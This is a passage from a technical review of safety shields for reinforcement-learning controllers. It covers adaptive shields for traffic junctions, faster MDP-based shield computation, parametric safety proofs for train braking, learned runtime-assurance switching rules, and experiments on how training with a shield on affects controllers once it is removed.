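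The cut-off, the largest queue that the model can represent, causes similar errors. Suppose the cut-off is 3 cars, 12 cars are waiting to the north and 3 to the east, and the controller selects east-west. The shield counts 3 cars on each road, so it rates both commands equally and does not intervene. An override would have left an imbalance of 8 cars instead of 10.

A low cut-off can also produce a harmful override. Suppose three cars are waiting to the north, three to the south and ten to the east. The controller correctly selects east-west, which leaves an imbalance of 3. The shield counts only three of the ten cars, so it calculates that an override would cut the imbalance from 4 to 1. The override would actually raise it from 3 to 6.

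Even with perfect information, the shield's decision depends on how it scores traffic. The 2019 shield added up the cars on each axis, north-south and east-west, while Pranger and colleagues compare the longest queue on each axis. With five cars to the north, three to the east and three to the west, the first score gives green to east-west, by six to five, and the second gives it to north-south, by five to three.

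Sensor errors can be harder to notice. *Benchmarking for Adaptive Shielding* (Deixelberger, 2021), a master's thesis on the same project, describes one that arose when the researchers imported real street maps into their simulator. The import split long lanes into short sections, and the simulator reported only the cars on the section next to the junction. A queue could fill the whole street while the shield counted at most two cars. Deixelberger fixed this by joining sections until they had room for the longest queue in the model. A real junction with detectors only near the stop line would have the same problem.

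### A shield that updates its own model

Pranger and colleagues designed a shield that corrects its arrival probabilities and its cut-off during operation. The shield's model includes the four queue lengths and the controller's current command, so it predicts the next queue lengths and the controller's next command together.

For each state and each setting of the lights, a program keeps a count for every state that could follow. If each of the four queues can change by at most one car and the controller has two commands, there are 3⁴ × 2 = 162 possible next states. Without prior knowledge of which are more likely, the program starts each count at 1, which gives each next state an estimated probability of about 0.6 per cent.

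After each step, the program multiplies the relevant counts by a discount d, a number below 1, and adds 1 to the count of the state that actually followed. With d = 0.9, that count becomes 1.9 and the others fall to 0.9. The estimated probability of the observed change is then

1.9 / (1.9 + 161 × 0.9) ≈ 1.3 per cent.

The discount gives older observations less weight, so the estimates can follow a change in traffic, but it also limits their accuracy. As the same state and setting recur, the latest observation's weight in the estimate approaches 1 − d. That is 10 per cent at d = 0.9 and 70 per cent at d = 0.3, the value used in the single-crossing experiment.

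The program also checks whether any queue has exceeded its cut-off since the last update. If so, it raises that cut-off to the longest queue observed. It never lowers a cut-off. It then builds a new model, computes a new shield from it and starts using that shield immediately. In the experiments, these updates happened every 500 steps, after an initial period of 1,000 steps. Pranger and colleagues suggest that a statistical test for changes in the average queue could avoid unnecessary updates.

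These updates can't correct for a faulty sensor. If the detectors never report more than two cars, a cut-off of 3 will never rise, however long the real queue gets.

### Tests with changing traffic

The first test used a single crossing for 6,000 one-second steps. Traffic was evenly spread until step 500, when the share arriving on the east-to-west road rose to 65 per cent. The cut-off started at 3 on all four approaches. Pranger and colleagues compared shields with penalties of 5, 7 and 9 per override, and gave the penalty and the imbalance equal weight.

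Without a shield, waiting times were short until the traffic changed and then rose sharply. All three shields eventually cut them by orders of magnitude. The shields with higher charges took longer to start intervening, because in their model the charge outweighed the benefit of an override until the cut-offs had risen. With a cut-off of 3, the imbalance in the model can't exceed 3, so even the lowest charge was more than an override could save in one step. An override could be worthwhile only through its effect on later steps.

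With a charge of 5, the cut-off for the busiest queue rose to 7 by step 2,500 and to 11 by step 4,500. After several updates, all three shields reached the same waiting times and interference rates.

The controller in this test was a fixed timer that gave each direction 20 seconds of green, or 45 seconds according to Deixelberger. It was not trained and could not react to the queues, so the test gives no direct evidence about learned controllers, which may already respond to some of the change and leave the shield less to correct.

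For the second test, the researchers simulated part of Helsinki and blocked a section of highway from step 1,000 to step 6,000. Cars detoured through smaller streets, which changed the traffic at two highway junctions and four side-road junctions, each with its own shield. Without shields, waiting times rose as traffic became congested, and the shields again reduced them by orders of magnitude. The paper describes the controller as optimised for the usual traffic, but Deixelberger explains that the map import generated the controllers automatically and that they too had fixed durations. Both the paper and the thesis leave tests on RL-trained controllers to future work.

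It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from adapting. The reported results for both tests compare adaptive shields with no shield, and include no fixed shield with a high cut-off from the start. Pranger and colleagues found that changing the discount made little difference at the single crossing, and they note that most states come up too rarely to provide much data. The larger cut-offs may therefore have helped more than the improved probabilities.

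### Replacing the adversary with probabilities

An adaptive shield must be recalculated often, and the original game-based method is slow. Pranger and colleagues sped it up by treating the controller as a random part of the environment, with probabilities estimated from its past commands. This makes the shield the only decision-maker, so the problem becomes an ordinary MDP. They compared the two methods' calculation times for a junction with the same cut-off on every approach.

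| Cut-off | Game against the controller (seconds) | MDP (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 14.3 | 0.079 |
| 8 | 377 | 0.124 |
| 9 | 632 | 0.158 |
| 10 | more than 900 | 0.224 |
| 20 | not completed | 2.997 |
| 30 | not completed | 15.481 |

At a cut-off of 9, the MDP was 4,000 times faster, which matters in practice at the single crossing. By step 6,000, the shield with a charge of 9 had cut-offs of 10, 9, 13 and 4, which allow 7,700 combinations of queue lengths. That is between the numbers for uniform cut-offs of 8 and 9, so a game of this size would probably take about 500 seconds, which is the time between updates.

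The drawback is that the shield's guarantee no longer holds for every possible controller. The MDP shield minimises the average cost for a controller that behaves as estimated, but it sets no limit on the cost for one that behaves differently.

Suppose a controller has so far repeated a harmful red light only 20 per cent of the time. The model then predicts that such a red will last 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 steps on average, so the estimated harm may be too small to justify the penalty for an override. If the controller starts to hold the light at red permanently, the shield's estimate of the harm will be too low until an update corrects the probabilities. The controller that brought the city to a standstill in the 2019 study would have looked reliable at first in the same way.

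The probabilistic model also makes the shield partly dependent on training again. Controllers trained on different traffic issue different commands, which lead to different estimates and different shields. This can be an advantage, because the shield no longer has to prepare for malicious commands that a competent controller would never issue. Pranger and colleagues report that the two kinds of shield performed equally well, but they give no details of the comparison.

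### Guarantees when the plant's behaviour is unknown

A shield can still guarantee safety when its designer does not know exactly how the plant behaves, if the designer knows enough about the form the uncertainty can take. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a train that must stop before a given point. The train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown constants. An expert proves in advance that the shield is safe for any values of θ and φ within certain bounds, and measurements during the journey then tighten those bounds.

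If the commanded braking rate is B, θ is at least θ_min and φ is at most φ_max, the train can always brake at a rate of at least θ_minB − φ_max. At speed v, its stopping distance is therefore at most

v² / [2(θ_minB − φ_max)].

Suppose a train is travelling at 40 metres per second with a commanded braking rate of 1 metre per second squared. If θ is at least 0.5 and φ is at most 0.1, the shield has to allow 2,000 metres for stopping. If measurements show that θ is at least 0.9 and φ is at most 0.05, about 940 metres is enough. Without new measurements, the train remains safe but has to brake earlier.

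The guarantee is probabilistic, because noisy measurements can occasionally produce a wrong bound. It also assumes that the equation has the right form and that the measurement noise is normally distributed with a known standard deviation. If the rails become wet during the journey, θ is no longer constant and the proof does not apply. Feng and colleagues handle one such change, a varying slope, by assuming a known limit on how quickly its effect can change along the track.

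Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume less about the probabilities. Their shield must be given the states that can follow each command, but it learns how often each state follows. At a junction, for example, the designer would have to know that at most one car can arrive per step, but not how likely an arrival is.

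The shield can represent its uncertainty about a command's risk as an interval. If the interval is 10 to 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, a robust shield uses the higher figure and blocks the command, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and permits it. Brorholt and colleagues tested three ways to estimate the probabilities. All three approach the true values with unlimited data, but only one gives a guarantee with finite data. In the experiments, its intervals had at least a 90 per cent chance of containing the whole true model. This method needed the most data, and its intervals sometimes stayed too wide for the shield to find commands within the limit. Brorholt and colleagues used a method without this guarantee for most of their tests.

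Accurate intervals alone do not make the controller safe. As with the probabilistic shields described earlier, the limit applies to each command, so the total risk across commands can exceed it. If no command meets the limit, the shield permits those close to the safest. In a simulated aircraft-avoidance task with a limit of 5 per cent, usually no command met the limit, and about 8 per cent of flights under the final policy were unsafe. The robust shield was also not always safer than the optimistic one. Early data could make a mediocre route look safer than routes with little data, and the robust shield then kept the controller on that route.

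The shield also has to look far enough ahead. In one test, the controller chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then followed the chosen road for 100 steps. When the shield looked no more than 75 steps ahead, 40.1 per cent of journeys under the final policy were unsafe, compared with none when it looked at least 100 steps ahead.

Brorholt and colleagues also assume that the probabilities never change, so they count old and new observations equally. This would be a problem at a junction where traffic shifts. Suppose cars arrive in 20 per cent of the first 10,000 steps and in 80 per cent of the next 1,000. An estimate that weights all steps equally would still be only about 25 per cent. With a discount of 0.99 it would be close to 80 per cent, but it would keep fluctuating by about 3 percentage points even if traffic then stayed the same. A designer therefore has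 to choose between a fast response and steady convergence.

### Shields that are themselves learned

A designer can also train the rule that decides when to override, in which case the shield may also depend on training conditions. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) trained such a rule for a Simplex-style system that switches between an untrusted controller and a backup. In one version, the rule received a reward of 1 for each step under the untrusted controller and a large penalty for entering an unsafe state.

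They prove that a sufficient penalty is

r_max / [γⁿ(1 − γ)],

where r_max is the largest reward for one step, γ is the discount factor and n is the number of states. The highest possible total reward is r_max/(1 − γ). In their model, a rule that uses only the present state either reaches an unsafe state within n steps or never does. Dividing by γⁿ keeps the penalty large enough even if the violation comes late. Any such rule that leads to a violation then has a negative total.

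With γ = 0.995 and 10,000 states, the formula gives a penalty of about 10²⁴. Miller and colleagues replaced n, the number of states, with the maximum number of steps in an episode, which reduces the penalty to about 1,500 when that maximum is 400.

The theorem guarantees safety if the learned rule is optimal and its total reward is not negative. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't guarantee finding the optimal rule, so the researchers tested the rule after each of 20 rounds of training and kept the best version that had no violations. The theorem also covers only a single starting state.

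The researchers tested those separately, training each rule on one variation of a task and then running it in two others, where the following vehicle started at a different position and speed relative to the leader. The learned rule had no violations in any of them. The table compares it with a standard method that calculates which states the vehicles could reach under the untrusted controller and switches if any are unsafe. The figures are the percentage of time the untrusted controller was in control, so higher is better.

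| Task | Learned rule, training start | Learned rule, other starts | Standard method, training start | Standard method, other starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 54 | 65 and 72 | 12 | 15 and 19 |
| Vehicle following a circling leader | 53 | 49 and 48 | 36 | 20 and 24 |
| Same task with an obstacle | 53 | 49 and 54 | 78 | 76 and 76 |
| Aircraft among obstacles | 89 | 86 and 89 | 65 | 65 and 66 |

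The standard method used the untrusted controller more than the learned rule did in the task with an obstacle and in the task with four followers (54 per cent against 47). The researchers tested the group of four only from the training start. Miller and colleagues conclude that training had produced a safe rule in these tasks, but not the best one. With the circling leader, a simpler method based on simulations also used the untrusted controller more than the learned rule did, without violations.

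The learned rule again had no violations in further tests with 100 random set-ups per task. For any one task, this is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. The margins were sometimes small. The vehicle came within about a tenth of a second of the forbidden zone when following the circling leader.

The variations changed only the starting conditions and kept the same untrusted controller. The switching rule had learned from the consequences of that controller's commands, so it might switch too late if a designer replaced the controller with one trained on different traffic. A safety shield computed from a game does not have this weakness.

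Kwon and colleagues' shield for robots depends on training because it relies on a neural network's predictions. The network was trained on 1,000 recorded episodes and then kept fixed. The recordings came from a trained controller, so they may contain few of the dangerous situations where accurate predictions matter most. The shield widens its safety margin only after some predictions have been poor. Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" if the recordings cover extreme conditions poorly, and recommend tests with rare events and larger changes in the robot's dynamics.

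## Training with the shield switched on

In the 2019 traffic-light experiment, shields were added after the controllers had been trained. A designer can instead switch the shield on during training. Controllers trained this way tend to work better with their shield than controllers given one afterwards. However, some controllers trained with a shield fail or break the safety rule when it is off.

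Both kinds of shield, listing and correcting, can run during training. According to *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022), a designer can easily build a correcting shield from a listing one. The correcting shield passes on the controller's command if that command is on the list, and otherwise issues one from the list.

The names for these arrangements are confusing because "pre-shield" and "post-shield" can also refer to timing, besides the meanings given earlier. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) uses "pre-shield" for a shield that is active during training and "post-shield" for one that a designer adds afterward. *It's Time to Play Safe* (2020) uses the terms for a shield attached before or after the system.

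### What disappears from the training data

A shield changes which states a controller visits in training, even if the designer doesn't change the simulated traffic. In the railway example, the queue on the farm road never reaches six cars, and the controller never encounters five waiting cars while the main road's light must still stay green. It therefore gets no practice in those states and no evidence that they are bad.

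Training with the shield on can make learning easier, because the controller has fewer situations to learn to handle. But a shield that keeps queues short might remove much of the practice with long queues that makes training in heavy traffic useful. This is an inference, since none of the experiments below varied the training traffic.

### Crediting an overridden command

With a correcting shield, the designer also has to choose which command to record a reward under during training. If the controller proposes command A and the shield executes command B instead, the reward that follows results from B.

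Suppose three cars are waiting on the farm road, which has a green light. Command A switches the green to the main road, and command B leaves it on the farm road. The shield blocks A and issues B, which earns a reward of −4. Without the shield, A would have earned −100 on average, because the queue might reach the railway line. The controller already has the right estimate for B, −4, but only an untested guess of −2 for A. Each new record moves an estimate halfway to the recorded reward, and estimates don't include later rewards.

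| Record after each override | Estimate for A after one override | After two overrides | Command the controller then prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 under A | −3 | −3.5 | A, by a shrinking margin |
| −4 under B | −2 | −2 | A |
| −5 under A (the reward and a penalty of 1) | −3.5 | −4.25 | B |

If the program records the reward under A, the two estimates converge on −4 and the controller ends up nearly indifferent between the actions. The estimate for A is correct as long as the shield stays in place, because proposing A leads to −4. If an engineer removes the shield, the estimate is wrong by 96 points.

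Recording the reward under B accurately reflects what happened at the junction but leaves the estimate for A unchanged, so the controller keeps proposing A and the shield keeps overriding it. If the estimate had been −8 instead of −2, the controller would have preferred B from the start. The outcome therefore depends on an estimate that no experience has corrected. A neural network might still change its estimate for A as a side effect of learning about other states.

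With the penalty, the controller prefers B after two overrides and would choose it even without the shield. It has learned only that proposing A brings a small extra penalty, not how dangerous A is. If the shield is too cautious, the controller learns to be equally overcautious.

A listing shield avoids the bookkeeping problem because the plant always receives the command the controller chose. But the shield never lets the controller try A, so the guess of −2 is not corrected, and the controller may choose A as soon as the list is removed.

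Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) describe another option in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* and plan to test it later. The program records the actual reward under B and adds a second record for A, with an estimate of the reward A would have earned. In the example, it would record −4 under B and −100 under A. This teaches the controller about the danger without an accident, but it needs a model that can predict the outcome of a command that was never carried out.

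### Adding the shield before or after training

In *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt (2022), a student at Aalborg University, compared the two policies in a game with a bouncing ball. Ten times a second, the controller chose whether to swing a hammer at the ball. A swing had no effect if the ball was less than four metres up. The controller had to keep the ball from ever coming to rest, using as few swings as possible. Controllers that trained without the shield received a penalty each time the ball stopped. The table gives results for two-minute games after 12,000 training games.

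| Controller | Shield during the test | Swings per game | Stops per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the shield | On | 36.9 | 0 |
| Trained without it, penalty of 1,000 | Off | 39.5 | 0.006 |
| Trained without it, penalty of 1,000 | On | 63.7 | 0 |
| Never swings | On | 69.2 | 0 |

Without a shield, the penalised controller let the ball stop about once in 170 games. The shield eliminated these stops but increased the number of swings by 61 per cent, almost to the number needed when the shield forces every swing. Brorholt explains that the shield may force a swing at a poor point in the ball's flight. The shield overrode only 3.4 per cent of the controller's decisions, but with 1,200 decisions in a game, that is about 41 forced swings, or roughly two thirds of all swings. A shield that rarely intervenes can therefore still make most of the decisions that matter.

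A penalty of 10 was too small. The controller learned never to swing and let the ball stop about five times a game. With a shield, it did no better than the player that never swings.

Brorholt and colleagues extended the comparison to five systems, including a voltage converter and an oil pump, and trained ten controllers for each set-up. Controllers trained with the shield generally did better than those given it afterwards. In a cruise-control task, where a car must follow another closely without hitting it, the average penalty was 6,912 with the shield in training and 11,371 with the shield added later.

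The researchers also tried to reduce this gap by choosing better replacement commands. The figure of 11,371 comes from a shield that picks at random among the safe commands. Picking the safe command the controller ranked highest, as Alshiekh and colleagues had suggested, raised the cost by 1 per cent. A rule optimised for low cost reduced it by 5 per cent but led to 29 per cent more overrides. Most of the gap therefore came from the controller's own strategy, which it had learned without the shield.

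Neither Aalborg study tested the shield-trained controllers with the shield off. In the ball game, when the shield overrode a command, the training program recorded the outcome as if the controller's own command had produced it, and added no penalty for the override. A swing that the shield forced counted the same in training as one that the controller chose, so the controller had no incentive to make the necessary swings itself.

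The online-shielding study that used the game Snake has a more serious gap, because it did not report how the controller trained without a shield would have done with one added. Its results therefore do not separate the shield's effect on learning from its protection during play. Könighofer and colleagues trained one controller with a listing shield that looked 15 steps ahead, and another without a shield. The shielded controller won about 96 per cent of its games, and the unshielded one about 54 per cent. The shielded controller scored highly from the very start of training, before it could have learned much, so a large part of its lead probably came from the shield's protection during play. The only input the paper describes is the distance to the next apple. If that was all the unshielded controller could observe, it could not have learned to avoid the other snake.

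### Switching the shield off again

Hamilton and colleagues ran the tests that these studies lack. They trained 880 controllers, ten for each of 88 set-ups, and tested each one 100 times with a shield and 100 times without. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from its target and must come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second. A shield enforces a speed limit that gets lower as the spacecraft approaches.

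The table shows results for two-dimensional docking with PPO, one of the two learning methods in the study. Both shields switch to a backup controller when necessary. One checks a safe set that the designer worked out in advance, and the other simulates where the backup would take the craft. The violations are the average number of time steps per flight in which the craft broke the limit with the shield off.

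| Training | Safe set: docked, shield on | Docked, shield off | Violations | Simulation: docked, shield on | Docked, shield off | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 | 73% | 27% | 144 |
| No shield, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1 | 91% | 93% | 1 |
| Shield, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Shield, penalty for overrides | 88% | 89% | 1 | 73% | 46% | 148 |
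| Shield, reward recorded under the replacement | 0% | 0% | 18 | 2% | 0% | 90 |

Success at the task can hide reliance on the shield. Controllers trained with the safe-set shield and no penalty learned to dock but relied on the shield to keep them within the speed limit. After the researchers switched it off, the controllers docked almost as often but broke the speed limit in 155 of about 230 steps.

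Hamilton and colleagues treat a large drop in performance without the shield as a sign that a controller has learned to depend on it, which they write can happen only after training with one. But in their own results with the simulation-based shield, controllers that had never trained with a shield also fell, from docking in 73 per cent of flights to 27 per cent. Removing a useful shield evidently hurts a controller that flies unsafely, whether or not it trained with one. Comparing controllers with the shield off is a fairer test. Those trained with the shield docked in 34 per cent of flights, slightly more than the 27 per cent for those trained without a shield or penalty. Shielded training had therefore not made controllers worse at flying alone, but it had kept them from experiencing the violations that, when penalised, taught other controllers to dock safely in 93 per cent of flights.

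Chance accounts for some of the differences. The controllers in the table's first two rows trained without a shield, so their results with the shield off should be about the same for both shields, but they differ by 20 and 25 percentage points, even though each figure averages ten training runs. A gap of that size between two rows is therefore weak evidence. The fall from 92 to 34 per cent is stronger evidence because it compares the same controllers with and without the shield.

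A penalty for overrides worked with the safe-set shield but not with the simulation-based one. The penalty was only 0.001 points per override, compared with at least 0.1 points per violation in training without a shield. With the simulation-based shield, the controllers triggered about 108 overrides per flight, for a total penalty of 0.11 points, while docking earned one point. A larger penalty might have taught them to fly within the limit, but Hamilton and colleagues leave its size to future work. In three-dimensional docking, the same penalty was enough, and the controllers docked in 92 per cent of flights without the shield, with about one violation per flight.

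Controllers trained with the reward recorded under the replacement command performed worst. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the shield's corrections kept these controllers from exploring alternatives near the limit. PPO also treats the recorded commands as the output of its current policy, which is wrong whenever the backup produced them. Even in the easy pendulum task, PPO controllers trained this way lasted all 200 steps with the shield but only 65 on average without it. The other PPO controllers balanced the pendulum equally well with or without the shield.

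Controllers trained with SAC, the study's second learning method, rarely docked, so the docking results provide little evidence about whether they rely on a shield.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) also measured the effect of removing a shield. Its controllers choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one, and longer waits reduce communication. Without the shield and its penalty, the average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for a pole balanced on a cart, and from 0.281 to 0.222 for a four-rotor drone. The researchers removed the override and the penalty together, so the results do not show how much each contributed.

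Another of its tests kept the shield on but fixed the waiting time. For the pendulum, the shield intervened in 80.6 per cent of steps, and the system behaved like its standard backup controller. Training with a shield can therefore produce a system that the shield controls most of the time.

### Choosing between the two policies

Training a controller with the shield switched on makes sense if the two will always operate together. The controller can learn which commands the shield blocks and plan around them, as in the ball game and the cruise-control task. Training with the shield is also the only reasonable choice on real equipment, where a violation could destroy the plant. A designer who trains this way should treat the shield as part of the plant, because the controller's estimates are correct only for the plant and shield together.

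In a simulator, failures do no damage, so a controller can learn from them. Hamilton and colleagues found that training with penalties for violations and no shield was the most reliable way to produce controllers that perform well on their own. But such a controller has never had a shield override its actions. One of their shields, a safety filter for three-dimensional docking, intervened at every step. Controllers trained with penalties and no shield docked in 80 per cent of flights without this filter and in 3 per cent with it.

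The same filter was just as harmful in training. Controllers from all three kinds of shielded training had identical average scores with the filter on, because it left them no influence, and none of them ever docked with it off. Training with a shield can help only if the shield leaves the controller enough freedom to learn.

A designer could also train with penalties first and then continue with the shield on, so that the controller would learn from failures before it learned to work with the shield's corrections. Hamilton and colleagues propose comparing shielding during training with retraining afterwards, but they have not done so.

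Their tests are the most direct evidence of what happens if an engineer later removes a shield. The ball game and the Snake study don't show this, because their shield-trained controllers always kept their shields. None of these studies trained a controller with one shield and tested it with a different one. A new safety shield would still enforce its rule if its model were right, but the controller might rely on overrides that no longer happen, or trigger new ones at bad moments. The same could happen with Pranger and colleagues' adaptive shield, since each update can change which commands it overrides.
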